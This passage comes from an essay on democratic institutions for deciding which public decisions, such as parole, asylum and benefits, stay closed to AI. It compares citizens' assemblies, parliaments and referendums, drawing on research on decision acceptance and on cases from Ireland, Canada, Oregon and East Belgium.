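The political theorist Robert Goodin replied by citing Rae and Taylor's result that simple majority rule can give a voter the best odds of getting her way. He argued that someone who accepts majority decisions for that reason is not deferring blindly, and Lafont agreed.

This concession is larger than it looks. If an assembly is a fair sample and splits 60 to 40, an outsider who doesn't know how she differs from other people has roughly a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority after the same briefing. That gives her a weak reason to expect agreement. Lafont adds that people care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose. Lafont's argument is strongest for people who know that they differ from most others. For example, someone who believes that only a being with a conscience may judge guilt can predict that she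 will often be outvoted.

Other critics point out that Lafont defends the power of courts to strike down laws, although judges are much less like the public than assembly members are. She replies that anyone can bring a case and that courts publish reasons, which the losers can use to reopen the debate. But an assembly could also publish reasons, take submissions from outsiders and hear challenges to its decisions. If it did all this, it would be hard to explain why a binding ruling by nine judges respects citizens but a binding vote by 200 of their fellow citizens doesn't.

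In her reply to critics in the symposium, Landemore wrote that the legitimacy of the whole system requires referendums, and that citizens should be able to force one by collecting signatures. She was less sure how often to hold them, but thought the law might require one on certain subjects. Lafont is open to giving assemblies some power. She likes a Belgian proposal under which citizens would choose the subject and only proposals that an assembly approved would go to parliament. The two disagree more about how a country should make most of its laws than about a single change to a reserved list. That wider dispute has continued in *The Lottocratic Mentality*, a 2024 defence of electoral democracy by Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, which Pénigaud de Mourgues reviews at length in *The Oasis and the Mirage*.

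One of Lafont's examples is close to a reserved decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagined a country where mild criminal sentences work well until an offender who was spared prison commits a horrific crime, and politicians compete to demand harsher sentences. Pettit would protect the policy by giving it to a commission that includes ordinary citizens. Lafont replies that the only lasting protection is to persuade the public. No politician could easily bring back the death penalty in most of Europe, because most Europeans have settled their views on it. By the same reasoning, an assembly could keep sentencing closed to AI for a few years, but a single scandal about a lenient human judge could overturn that decision if the public had never heard the reasons for it.

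Lafont would therefore use assemblies to start public debates. She thinks they are especially useful on issues where the public has no opinion yet, such as new technologies, because members can identify which decisions matter enough for everyone to hear about. The public has no opinion yet on many uses of AI in government.

Policy Exchange's *Citizens' Assemblies*, a critical report from a British think tank, found that voters rejected the assembly's recommendation in 58 per cent of the cases that went to a public vote, and that the assemblies were on average 25 percentage points more progressive than the public. Landemore cites OECD figures showing that public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81 per cent of 55 cases with data. But those figures measure what officials accepted, so they are weak evidence of what voters would accept. Few assemblies have led to a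 public vote, and the ones that did mostly dealt with contentious subjects. Still, a country that made its assembly's decisions binding should expect some that the public would have voted down.

Some entries on the list may be beyond any majority's authority to change. Lafont argues that outvoting people is never enough to settle a question about their fundamental rights. If a defendant has a fundamental right to a human judge, she must be able to defend it in court whether parliament, the voters or an assembly took it away. The same argument would be hard to make about decisions on market stall permits.

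### Do losers care who decided?

None of these arguments depends on what people currently think. Lafont makes this point about surveys of assemblies, which can show whether people would accept a decision but not whether anyone had the right to make it. A government choosing an amendment rule needs to know both, because people who reject a decision may evade it or elect somebody to reverse it.

Researchers usually study acceptance by giving participants a short description of an invented decision. They randomly vary who made the decision, and sometimes the result, then ask participants whether the process was fair and whether they would accept the outcome. Comparing the answers of participants who didn't get the outcome they wanted under different procedures shows how much the procedure matters to them.

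Who makes a decision generally matters less to people's acceptance of it than whether they get the result they want. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reported many Swedish experiments, some with invented decisions and some with real ones. People were more willing to accept decisions they thought had been made fairly, but whether they liked the result had by far the largest effect.

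Procedure can still offset some of the effect of losing. Vittori et al. (2024) showed Italians two descriptions of divisive policies and varied who was involved in deciding. Respondents preferred a referendum in which citizens decided alone, and they also liked parliament to consult experts before voting. The outcome remained crucial to how fair they thought the process was, but losers under some procedures were as satisfied as some groups of winners under others.

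Adding an assembly to the process also seems to help if its advice is followed. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, ran an experiment in Ireland, where people know citizens' assemblies from the referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. When an assembly had advised on the decision, people thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept a result they disliked, even if a referendum followed. This held only when the assembly's recommendation became law. In Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) found that ignoring an assembly's advice can lower support for the political system. An assembly on the reserved list could therefore do more harm than good if the government intends to ignore its advice.

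Acceptance may also depend on who sits on the assembly. Germann's *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, an experiment with 1,308 people, found that involving an assembly could substantially raise the perceived legitimacy of the process, but that even minor biases in its membership mattered. But telling people which groups were over- or under-represented in Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly had little effect on their willingness to accept its recommendations. Perhaps people react more to bias in an invented assembly because they know little else about it.

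People seem less likely to support a citizens' assembly if its decisions are binding. Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger (2023) found that few Germans wanted to give assemblies binding power, and surveys elsewhere show that people generally disapprove of replacing elected bodies with them. People may become more comfortable with the idea as they see more assemblies at work. In Northern Ireland, where elected parties often block each other, the public supported letting an assembly decide even when they disagreed with the decision. Support was lower among people with strong ideological views, and politicians were willing to let an assembly recommend but not decide.

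Taking part in an assembly may reconcile its members to losing, but it can't do that for the millions who weren't there. In *Losers’ consent in a deliberative assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues studied an assembly of about 100 people held in June 2023. The losing side largely embraced the outcome, according to the National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome*. In Germany, where 1,552 people took part in a simulated online assembly on euthanasia or alcohol sales, winners still accepted the result more readily than losers.

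Most of these experiments cover a single decision, but a reserved list would produce many. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes an experiment with 2,146 people in Ireland in January 2019 that randomly varied how many of three referendums each person lost. Each additional loss reduced people's acceptance of the decision and their belief that the process was legitimate. After three losses, they also thought less of the political system as a whole.

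Holding a separate vote on each kind of decision protects voters from misleading packages, though it can also leave the same people on the losing side repeatedly. If the votes are independent, someone with a 60 per cent chance of being on the winning side each time has only a 6 per cent chance of losing three in a row. But people who distrust AI in general, or who want it used wherever possible, may lose every time.

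All of this evidence has two limits. Reading a paragraph about an invented law is very different from losing a human caseworker, and none of the experiments concerned a decision about AI. People may care more about having a say in decisions about AI, or may be more willing to leave them to experts.

### Polls on who should set the limits

Polls suggest that people want public authorities to set limits on AI but don't fully trust them to do so. In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 4,000 people in Britain who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely. The most common answer was an independent regulator, chosen by 41 per cent.

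The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 62 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a Pew survey of 25 countries the same year, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI well, while 53 per cent trusted the European Union to do so, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

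These polls cover little of what an amendment rule has to settle. A regulator usually enforces limits that somebody else has set, so a person who chose a regulator may still want parliament to decide whether AI can sentence criminals. Pew asked whom people trust, not who should have the final say. A more useful poll would describe a particular decision, such as opening disability claims to AI, and ask whether parliament, a referendum or a citizens' assembly should make it. It would then ask whether people would give the same answer if the decision went against them.

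### People abroad and people not yet born

Every national body makes some decisions that affect people who have no vote in it. Suppose a country lets AI decide visa applications. Almost all the applicants live abroad, and none of them can vote out the government, take part in a referendum or be invited to a citizens' assembly.

Political theorists disagree about who should have a say in such cases. One principle includes everyone a decision affects, and another includes everyone who has to obey it. Lafont thinks the first is a principle of justice, which requires a country to deal fairly with everyone it can't avoid affecting. She thinks the second is a principle of democracy, which requires that the people subject to a law can see themselves as its authors. On this view, a foreign visa applicant has a strong claim to fair treatment, and she also has some claim to a say in the visa rules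 because she must obey them.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Foreigners have little stake in whether AI approves building permits in Zurich. They have an enormous stake in whether it can launch American nuclear weapons, but Congress can change the rule on that without consulting anyone abroad. For visas and asylum, a citizens' assembly could at least include recent immigrants and hear from applicants. A referendum usually can't include either group, because election law fixes who may vote.

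An official can speak for people who aren't born yet. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review what public bodies do but can't veto it. Hungary had a separate parliamentary commissioner for the same purpose from 2008, until the constitution that Fidesz wrote reduced the post to a deputy commissioner's.

Asking some participants to speak for future people may also change a decision. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had small groups in Japan choose between taking more money now and leaving more for later groups. When one member spoke for the later groups, 60 per cent of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member. An assembly could easily copy this. But it is much clearer that future people would want money than that they would want human judges. They might resent losing the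 skills to judge cases without AI, or resent decades of avoidable mistakes by human judges.

### Could the whole world be consulted?

Some theorists would let people everywhere help set limits on AI. A global assembly on climate change in 2021 had 100 core members drawn by lot. In an assembly of that size, each member would represent about 82 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. India and China together would fill about 35 seats, and Palau would almost certainly have none.

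Landemore's proposed first step, a consultation through chatbots, could reach far more people. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Landemore admits that AI users aren't a fair sample of humanity and that the result would have limited legitimacy. But she points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on them and corrected this. That correction often took more than a century, however. The consultation would also miss many people who don't use AI, and they may be the most likely to want decisions kept for humans.

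The models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of those countries. She would use several models to check each other's output, and report results by region so that disagreements stay visible.

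The final document would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. It could therefore be a source of entries for a national reserved list, and campaigners could cite it when a government wanted to remove one. A national body would still have to make any change to the list.

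### Grading how democratic a decision is

Organisers of public consultations on AI tend to call them democratic, however little power the participants have. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale that measures how much power an authority that could otherwise act alone, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. They based it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which also describe a gradual transfer of control. Their example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the scale also fits a list of decisions closed to AI.

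| Level | What the democratic process does | Example for a reserved list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A minister alone opens visa decisions to AI |
| 1 | Informs the authority | An assembly gives advice, and the minister interprets it |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | An assembly's text becomes law unless the minister formally rejects it |
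| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The minister cannot reject the text |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | Any request to remove a decision from the list triggers a binding assembly |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Citizens control the amendment rule as well as the list |

Snohomish County's advisory assembly was at level 1. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", which sounded like at least level 2, but most of the proposals ended up as advice. An authority can also hand over power for a limited time, for example by making a decision binding for two years.

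A process can reach a high level and still be poor, so Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately. Their criteria include whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public knows about and trusts the process. They warn that moving up the scale with a poor process can lock in a poor decision. The Belgian panel heard no speakers from trade unions or digital rights groups, which would have mattered much more if its conclusions had been binding.

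The scale works best for companies. When a developer alone decides what its chatbot may say about an election, any move above level 0 gives the public some influence it didn't have. A parliament already answers to voters, and Ovadya and colleagues count elections as democratic processes too. So moving a reserved list from parliament to a binding assembly could look like a step up the scale but, if Lafont is right, leave most citizens with less say.

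## How can these bodies be combined in one rule?

A country can let different groups propose, examine and decide on changes to the reserved list. For example, a citizens' assembly has the time to examine a proposal, and parliament can turn it into workable law and find the money for it before voters decide.

Whoever writes a referendum proposal has a lot of power, even though voters make the final decision. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter from a 2025 book by George Tsebelis, explains that voters can only compare the proposal with existing law, so its sponsor can choose its favourite among the versions that a majority prefers to that law. Suppose officials now decide every asylum claim, and the voter in the middle would like AI to decide 20 per cent of them. She will accept any share below 40 per cent, because it is closer to 20 than zero is. A government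 that wanted to automate everything could propose 39 per cent and win. Competition between rival proposals would push the figure back towards 20, and an assembly that resembled the public would probably propose something near 20 from the start.

### Bodies in sequence and alternative routes

A rule can require several bodies to agree in sequence, or offer them as alternative routes, so that approval by any one is enough. If a change has an independent 0.6 chance of passing in each of two bodies, its overall chance is 0.36 when both must agree and 0.84 when either is enough. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* shows that, for any set of opinions, an extra requirement never makes a change easier and an extra route never makes it harder. Either may make no difference, for instance if voters would approve anything that parliament passes.

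In France, after both houses have approved a government's constitutional amendment in the same words, the president can send it either to a referendum or to a joint session of parliament, where it needs three fifths of the votes. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, another chapter of Tsebelis's book, describes one case of each. In 2000 a referendum cut the president's term from seven years to five, with 73.2 per cent in favour on a turnout of about 30 per cent. In 2008 a larger reform went to the joint session and passed by a single vote.

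A proposal that fails by one route can also pass by another. In 2003 Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, put fifteen reforms to a referendum. He had wanted a single Yes or No vote, but a court made him ask about each reform separately. More than 80 per cent of those voting supported each one, yet only one reached the minimum turnout of 25 per cent. Uribe then took his reforms to Congress, where he had to weaken the most controversial ones to get them passed.

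The rule that an extra route never makes change harder depends on supporters choosing the route. In Luxembourg, opponents can choose it too. Since 2003, an amendment has normally needed two votes in parliament, at least three months apart, but 16 of the 60 members or 25,000 voters can replace the second vote with a referendum. Whichever side expects to lose in parliament can seek a referendum instead, so voters in effect decide contested changes.

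Alternative routes to changing the list are riskiest when the government picks between them. The Venice Commission has warned that a government without the required majority in parliament may be tempted to go straight to a referendum, where a simple majority is usually enough. If either two thirds of parliament or half of the voters could open benefit decisions to AI, a government would use whichever route looked easier that year.

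A rule is safer if it allows several ways of proposing a change and makes the ways of approving it equally demanding. Nevada's process for amending its constitution comes fairly close to this. An amendment proposed by the legislature must pass both houses, pass them again after the next election, and then win a referendum. Citizens can bypass the legislature by collecting signatures equal to 10 per cent of the votes cast at the last general election, but their amendment must then win referendums at two successive general elections. Nevadans used this route in 1994 and 1996 to limit how long legislators could serve.

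### Ireland: two successes and a double defeat

Ireland is the best-known example of using an assembly, a parliament and a referendum in sequence. Both houses of parliament must pass a constitutional amendment, and a majority of voters must then approve it. Since 2012, governments have often asked an assembly for advice first. A convention of politicians and randomly selected citizens backed same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum in 2015.

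The abortion referendum of 2018 followed the same pattern. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, points out that 64 per cent of the assembly supported abortion without restriction and 66 per cent of voters then approved the amendment. The two results are not exactly comparable, because voters were deciding whether to remove a constitutional ban and let parliament legislate. But they knew roughly what parliament would do. The assembly had recommended a detailed legal framework, an all-party committee had broadly endorsed it, and the government had promised to legislate on those lines if the referendum passed.

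The next attempt went badly. In April 2021 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality made 45 recommendations, three of them for changes to the constitution. A parliamentary committee, the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Gender Equality, drafted wording for all three in *Unfinished Democracy* (2022). The government then wrote its own version and put only two changes to the voters.

| Subject | Assembly, 2021 | Parliamentary committee, 2022 | Government's text, 2024 |
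|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | The state "shall" take reasonable measures, inside and outside the home and family | The state shall "strive to support" care within families |
| Family | Protect private and family life, and not only for families based on marriage | A more expansive definition of family than the government's | Families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships" |
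| Equality | Refer explicitly to gender equality and non-discrimination | Drafted wording | Nothing |

On 8 March 2024, 67.7 per cent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 per cent rejected the care amendment, according to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*. Turnout was 44.4 per cent.

Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, found in its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) that 38 per cent of those who opposed the family amendment gave the poorly defined phrase "durable relationships" as their main reason, and 32 per cent said the wording was confusing or unclear. On care, 24 per cent of No voters called the wording unclear. The government had not legally defined a durable relationship or listed the tax, welfare or immigration rules that might change. Laura Cahillane, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional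 amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024), said that opposition parties and others had warned about the wording and the government had shown little interest in listening.

The assembly's own text might also have failed. Its family recommendation was no more precise than the government's phrase. Some critics disliked the care amendment because its commitment was too weak, but a stronger one might have frightened other voters. Glennon gives a broader explanation. On abortion, the assembly had worked on one clear question when many people wanted change, and voters could compare the existing ban with a detailed alternative. In 2024 it was harder to say what problem the amendments would solve.

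The schedule didn't help. The process lasted more than four years from the assembly's first meeting in January 2020, but voters had the text for only about three months. The government approved its proposals on 7 December 2023, both houses passed them on 24 January, and the vote came 44 days later. An Coimisiún Toghcháin now recommends publishing the wording at least 16 weeks before a referendum.

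A referendum on letting AI decide asylum claims could fail in the same way if it asked about "appropriate use of automated tools". Publishing the full law alongside the question would let voters see which claims the AI could refuse and who would hear appeals.

### British Columbia and Ontario: when voters don't follow the assembly

Two Canadian provinces each let a citizens' assembly write a proposal, then put it to voters unchanged. In British Columbia, 160 randomly selected citizens spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and chose a form of proportional representation by 146 votes to 7. The *Final Report* of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform sets out the referendum question, which told voters that the assembly had recommended the system.

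In May 2005 the proposal won a majority in 77 of British Columbia's 79 districts, but its 57.7 per cent of the vote fell short of the government's 60 per cent threshold. When the province asked voters again in 2009, support had fallen to 39.1 per cent, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2005, 2009, 2018 Electoral Referenda*, so the threshold did more than delay the proposal.

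A defender of the 60 per cent rule would say that it exposed shallow support, much as a second vote is meant to do. A critic would say that British Columbians had good reason to want change in 2005, soon after an election in which one party had won all but two of the seats, and that the rule made them miss their chance. Either way, the politicians who set the threshold owed their seats to the existing system. A government that wanted to keep automating benefit decisions could likewise set a high threshold to defeat an assembly's proposal without arguing against it.

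Ontario copied the procedure. According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *38th Parliament, 2nd Session* (2007), the province's citizens' assembly voted 94 to 8 for a mixed system, in which some members represent districts and others come from party lists. Ontario's referendum law required a public vote on any recommendation for change, and the cabinet wrote the question. In October 2007 only 36.9 per cent voted Yes.

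Of the assembly members who voted, 92 per cent wanted the change, against 37 per cent of the public. Chance in the draw can't explain a gap that wide. Months of study may have changed the members' minds, or people who already wanted reform may have been more likely to accept the invitation. Most voters had done no such study and were also choosing a government that day. Cristina Lafont identifies the problem that members resemble the public less as they learn more. A referendum afterwards respects the public's right to disagree, but it doesn't ensure that voters have heard the assembly's reasons.

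### Oregon: a small panel informs every voter

Oregon tries to pass those reasons on to voters. Since 2010 its Citizens' Initiative Review has brought together about two dozen voters, chosen to reflect the electorate, to spend several days on a single ballot measure. They question supporters and opponents and write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet sent to every registered voter. The panel can't change the measure or keep it off the ballot.

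*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* tested one of the first statements, which concerned longer compulsory sentences for some repeat offenders. Of the 24 panellists, 21 opposed the longer sentences. In an online experiment, reading the statement improved voters' knowledge of the issue and changed how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A separate telephone survey found a link between using the statement and voting choices, but its results were more mixed, and the link could exist because people who read such statements already think differently.

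The measure passed anyway, with about 57 per cent of the vote. A researcher can make sure that participants in an experiment read the page, but a voter at home can throw the pamphlet away. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, a later study by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, examines the 2012 reviews. It starts from the same problem, that people who vote directly on laws often lack essential information about them.

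This kind of panel would suit a reserved list because it is cheap and leaves the decision with the voters. It could also write the official explanation, which Zurich left to a government that opposed both texts on digital rights. But according to the Scholars Strategy Network, Oregon's reviews depend on private money, whereas a Massachusetts bill would have used the state budget. For a measure about AI, the obvious donors would include AI developers.

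### East Belgium: a permanent council sets the agenda

A government or legislature had to convene each of these assemblies, and Samuel Bagg's oversight jury would likewise depend on others for its proposals. The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of about 77,000 people, has gone furthest towards removing this dependence.

*Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019) reproduces the decree that the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community adopted in February 2019. A permanent council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, chooses the subject, writes the question and selects the experts. An assembly of 25 to 50 residents then makes recommendations. Its members seek consensus but can decide by a four-fifths majority if they don't reach it, and anyone who votes against can attach a written explanation.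 The council can exclude people with an unusually large personal interest, which in a debate about AI might include an employee of a company bidding for the contract.

Parliament doesn't have to follow the assembly's recommendations, but it must respond to them. A committee discusses them with the assembly in public, then issues an opinion with the responsible ministers, giving a reason for every rejection. It must hold another public meeting within a year to report on progress. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, parliament adopted 41 of the first four assemblies' recommendations, in whole or in modified form. Of the 14 recommendations on care, the first subject, 7 had some effect. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) gives the clearest case of a ban. In 2022, an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued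 for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

"In modified form" can mean many things, as France's climate convention showed. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) add in *The Ostbelgien Model* that parliament set aside some early recommendations because they were too vague to become law or because similar measures already existed. These researchers have followed the project from the start, and some of them helped to design it. Parliament's answers can also be slow. The sixth assembly's recommendations arrived in November 2024, and the full parliament adopted the final report on them in March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III* log.

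Parliament has also regained some control of the agenda. Pesch, of the local broadcaster BRF, reports that an amendment lets parliament's governing board propose subjects, with the council choosing from three. Velghe and colleagues say that at least one chosen subject must now come from that board. They see a benefit in citizens advising on laws that parliament is about to write, but think the board's influence needs watching. A study for the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) concluded that a permanent citizens' body must be independent of both the legislature and the executive to be legitimate.

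For a reserved list, the council's most useful power would be to propose additions. If it asked parliament to add dismissals to the list, parliament would have to hold a recorded vote and explain a refusal. This modest power would work better in a small region, where citizens meet their ministers in daily life, than in a country of 80 million. Still, it would stop a government from protecting its own software by never raising the issue.

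### Parole and asylum under three rules

Two changes to the list show how the choice of rule affects the result. The first closes parole decisions to AI, so that only a human board may decide whether to release a prisoner early. The second allows AI to make the first ruling on an asylum claim, before any appeal.

The three rules are illustrations, and no country uses them for AI. They are set in an imaginary country with one chamber of 300 members, all of whom vote. Five million people vote in any referendum, and more than half must approve. An assembly has 100 members and also decides by more than half. An ordinary bill takes six months, and a short bill that only adds a decision provisionally takes two. An assembly needs six months from request to final text, and a referendum follows 16 weeks after the last approval. No law there currently keeps AI out of parole decisions, but asylum decisions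 are on the reserved list.

Under the third rule, a provisional addition lapses after two years unless parliament confirms it, again by an ordinary majority. A removal can be requested by the government or by petition. It then needs approval from an assembly and in a referendum, but not from parliament.

| Rule | Change | Votes needed | Smallest group that can block | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
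| Two thirds of parliament | Either | 200 members | 101 members | 6 months |
| Assembly, then parliament, then referendum | Either | 51 assembly members, 151 members of parliament and just over 2.5 million voters | 50 assembly members | About 16 months |
| Provisional addition | Close parole | 151 members of parliament, and 151 again to confirm | 150 members | 2 months to take effect, up to 26 to confirm |
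| Removal by assembly and referendum | Open asylum | 51 assembly members and just over 2.5 million voters | 50 assembly members | About 10 months |

Suppose 170 members of parliament want to close parole decisions to AI, and 205 want to open asylum decisions to it because the government expects to save money on caseworkers. In a citizens' assembly of 100 people, 58 would close parole decisions and 45 would open asylum decisions. Among voters, 55 per cent favour each change.

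The two-thirds rule then gives the opposite result from the two mixed rules. It leaves parole open to AI, because the vote to close it falls 30 short, and opens asylum within six months. The mixed rules close parole and keep asylum reserved, because the assembly refuses to open it. These figures favour the mixed rules. With 210 members for closing parole and 190 for opening asylum, the two-thirds rule would have given the same result. The assembly might also have refused because of chance in who was drawn, which happens about 18 per cent of the time when public support is 55 per cent.

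Under the two-thirds rule, anyone trying to influence the list only has to win votes in parliament. A company that sells parole software needs the support of 101 members to keep its market, and a justice ministry that already uses the software may find most of them among the government's own members. On asylum, the government can pass the law without persuading anyone else. If it were ten votes short, it could offer a regional party a new hospital. A developer could also settle for an exception, such as letting AI refuse asylum claims that look "manifestly unfounded".

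The three-body sequence gives governments and developers more chances to interfere. A government can influence the assembly's question and choice of experts, rewrite its text in parliament, as Ireland's government did, and choose the date and wording of the referendum. A developer can supply experts, lobby members of parliament and pay for the campaign. These obstacles make it harder to remove asylum decisions from the list, but they also make it harder to add parole decisions, and the parole board can go on using its software for the sixteen months that the procedure takes.

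Parliament's power to rewrite the text is the easiest of these to limit. The rule could require parliament to vote first on the assembly's exact words. If parliament preferred its own version, both could go on the ballot, and voters could also choose which should take effect if both passed, as they do in Switzerland. The assembly could then write a page for voters, as Oregon's citizen panels do.

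The provisional rule is the fastest way to close parole decisions to AI, but a government with a majority could refuse to schedule the vote. A permanent council on the East Belgian model could force one. Two years later the software company would get another chance, but it would need 150 members to let the reservation lapse. Meanwhile, the justice ministry might keep the software and call its output advice. If the parole board nearly always followed that advice, a court could treat the output as a decision by AI, as the EU's Court of Justice did with credit scores.

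A less obvious drawback of leaving parliament out of removals is that it can make them easier. This rule drops one requirement of the three-body sequence, so opening asylum decisions to AI would be easier whenever parliament would have objected, and no harder otherwise. A developer that had lost in parliament could pay people to collect signatures for a petition, then concentrate on one assembly and one campaign. Tsebelis notes that some constitutions accept a smaller majority in parliament if a referendum follows. A similar compromise here would require an ordinary vote in parliament before the referendum, which would add about six months.

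Many of the people at risk couldn't vote in either referendum, because many countries bar asylum applicants and some or all prisoners from voting. An assembly can at least hear from refugees and former prisoners, so it is probably the more valuable step for these two changes. Requiring a referendum as well guards against an unrepresentative assembly, but the electorate would have little to lose from either change.

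Delay can also do harm here. Suppose the country handles 20,000 asylum claims a year, officials wrongly refuse 9 in 100 and the AI would wrongly refuse 7. Waiting sixteen months instead of six to open the decision to AI would mean about 330 extra wrongful refusals. If the AI instead wrongly refused 11 in 100, opening the decision would cause the same number of extra refusals every ten months, and closing it again would take 200 votes under the two-thirds rule.
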